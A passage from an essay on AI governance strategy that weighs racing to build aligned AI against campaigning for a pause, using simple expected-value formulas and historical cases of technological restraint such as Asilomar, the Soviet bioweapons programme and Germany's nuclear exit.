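*s*(1 − *s*)/2 + (*s*/2)(1 + *s*)/2 = 3*s*/4 − *s*²/4,

which keeps rising until *s* = 1. In this version, putting everything into safety is best whenever the rival can use at least a third of the work. The calculation ignores any difference in what the two developers would do with a safe AI, and Grace warns that her own results change a lot with the assumptions. But it shows that "better us than them" needs an argument, even from people who are sure that they are more careful.

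A separate AI Impacts post uses the Trojan horse to make a related point. Several cities might race to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, but that doesn't show that any of them would benefit from winning the race.

Some people reach the opposite conclusion to Dai's, that the field should have said less. henryaj compares the field with Leo Szilárd, the physicist who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. Szilárd kept his findings quiet and urged colleagues to do the same, then pressed the American government to build a bomb once he feared Germany was building one. henryaj suggests that people worried about AI should have tried secrecy first. Grace describes how physicists arranged for journals to check results and record who had found them without publishing the details. A similar arrangement could have slowed the spread of particular AI methods,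 but it would not have helped build public support for a pause.

### What past restraint shows

The objection that a long pause was never achievable is partly a claim about history, and there is more historical evidence against it than many people in the field supposed. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes dozens of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radioactive "death dust". Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

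Maas thinks such lists undercount cases of restraint, because people are more likely to remember weapons that countries built than ones they decided against. People may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked. His wider survey contains about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more analysis.

Some of the examples are weak evidence about a pause. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine. One reader found this very implausible, since batteries stored too little energy until recently. Another pointed out that many of the cases involve only one or two countries. This matters because skeptics generally accept that a government could slow AI at home but doubt that this would slow it worldwide.

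The 1975 meeting at Asilomar is a better comparison. Molecular biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At Asilomar they agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume, but still ruled out the riskiest experiments. The research was promising but had no large industry behind it yet. Experiments in ordinary laboratories were fairly easy to hide, but most of the scientists wanted to publish and relied on public grants, so funders could enforce the rules. AI companies have much more to lose and can pay for their own research. The biologists also knew what precautions to take, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, whereas nobody has comparable precautions for superintelligence.

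Restraint on human cloning, another of Grace's examples, has lasted longer. Cloning might make a country more competitive, but any advantage would take about twenty years to arrive because the clones would have to grow up. Most people also find the idea repellent. Although a secret cloning laboratory would be hard to find, it would be difficult to raise many cloned children without anyone noticing, and a genetic test could show whether they were clones. By contrast, a country that built superintelligence in secret might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals knew.

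The ban on biological weapons, Joy's model for relinquishment, did not stop the Soviet Union, which signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no inspections. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Soviet Union cheated even though it already had nuclear weapons, so biological weapons were probably less valuable to it than superintelligence would be. Its weapons laboratories also looked much like medical research laboratories, which made them hard to tell apart. Large AI data centres are easier to see, but inspectors would have the same difficulty with research on algorithms.

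Germany's exit from nuclear power may be the best evidence that preparation helps. Germany already had a long-established anti-nuclear movement and a Green party when the Fukushima disaster struck Japan in 2011. The media researchers Arlt and Wolling found that German opposition to nuclear energy rose from 31% to 73% within about a year. The government shut several reactors almost at once and closed the last in 2023, although nuclear power had supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. France kept its reactors after the same accident. Germany's case is roughly what Dai meant by opposing a race from a well-prepared position. But Germany could act alone without fearing that a neighbour would use nuclear power to dominate it, and anybody can see whether a reactor is running.

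Neither Grace nor Maas records how long people prepared in each case, so their examples can't show whether ten more years of work would have made an AI pause more likely. The examples do show that "it has never happened" is a poor argument against a pause.

Maas also explains why AI is hard to restrain. Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thinks AI largely lacks these features. It had more of them in 2010, when very few groups were trying to build AGI and none was selling anything like it, but hardly anyone outside the field believed in the danger then. The social scientist David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, observing that a technology is easiest to control before people can see why they should control it. Preparation can help by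 shortening the time between people seeing the danger and being able to act.

Some people still think any achievable pause would be too short to matter. One of Dai's readers expects at most a "speed bump". In a separate comment, a reader suggested that a ten-year pause might not solve problems that people have worked on for centuries, such as getting agents to act in the interests of those they serve. Yudkowsky used to be similarly pessimistic about lasting agreements. But *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, an online supplement to his book with Soares, says that stopping "might not even be all that hard".

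How useful the extra time would be depends on how fast alignment research can progress. One LessWrong user, asked to imagine having a hundred years, gave a gut estimate of a 25% chance of success and thought that enhancing human intelligence might be a better use of the time. Another was much more hopeful, because the field had made real progress with very little money. This user estimated that total spending on alignment and governance over twenty years was less than CERN's budget for one year, about €1.2 billion.

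### Building and banning at the same time

The alignment researcher who defended racing to solve alignment sees no conflict between the race and a ban on unfriendly AI. A critic replied that making the race "Plan A" means giving it more resources than anything else, including efforts to persuade others not to build dangerous AI. The researcher accepted that the two compete for money and people, but argued that both deserve some because the first million dollars spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth.

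Suppose that a share *x* of the field's money goes to alignment and the rest to a pause, and that the benefit of each grows with the square root of what it receives. The total benefit is

*a*√*x* + *b*√(1 − *x*),

where *a* and *b* measure how productive each kind of work is. The total is greatest when

*x*/(1 − *x*) = (*a*/*b*)².

If alignment work is three times as productive as work on a pause, it should get nine times as much money, which leaves 10% for a pause. In 2017, 10% of the $10.5 million that AI Impacts forecast would have been about $1 million, roughly what PauseAI now says it needs each year to grow as planned.

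The square root is only an assumption. A campaign too small to be noticed may achieve nothing, in which case a tiny organisation, such as the Singularity Institute in 2006, should commit to one plan. Money was also not the only concern, because people in the field feared that a campaign would lose them the goodwill of AI researchers. On the other hand, the formula treats the two kinds of work as separate, even though a pause would give alignment researchers more time to do the research that would allow the pause to end.
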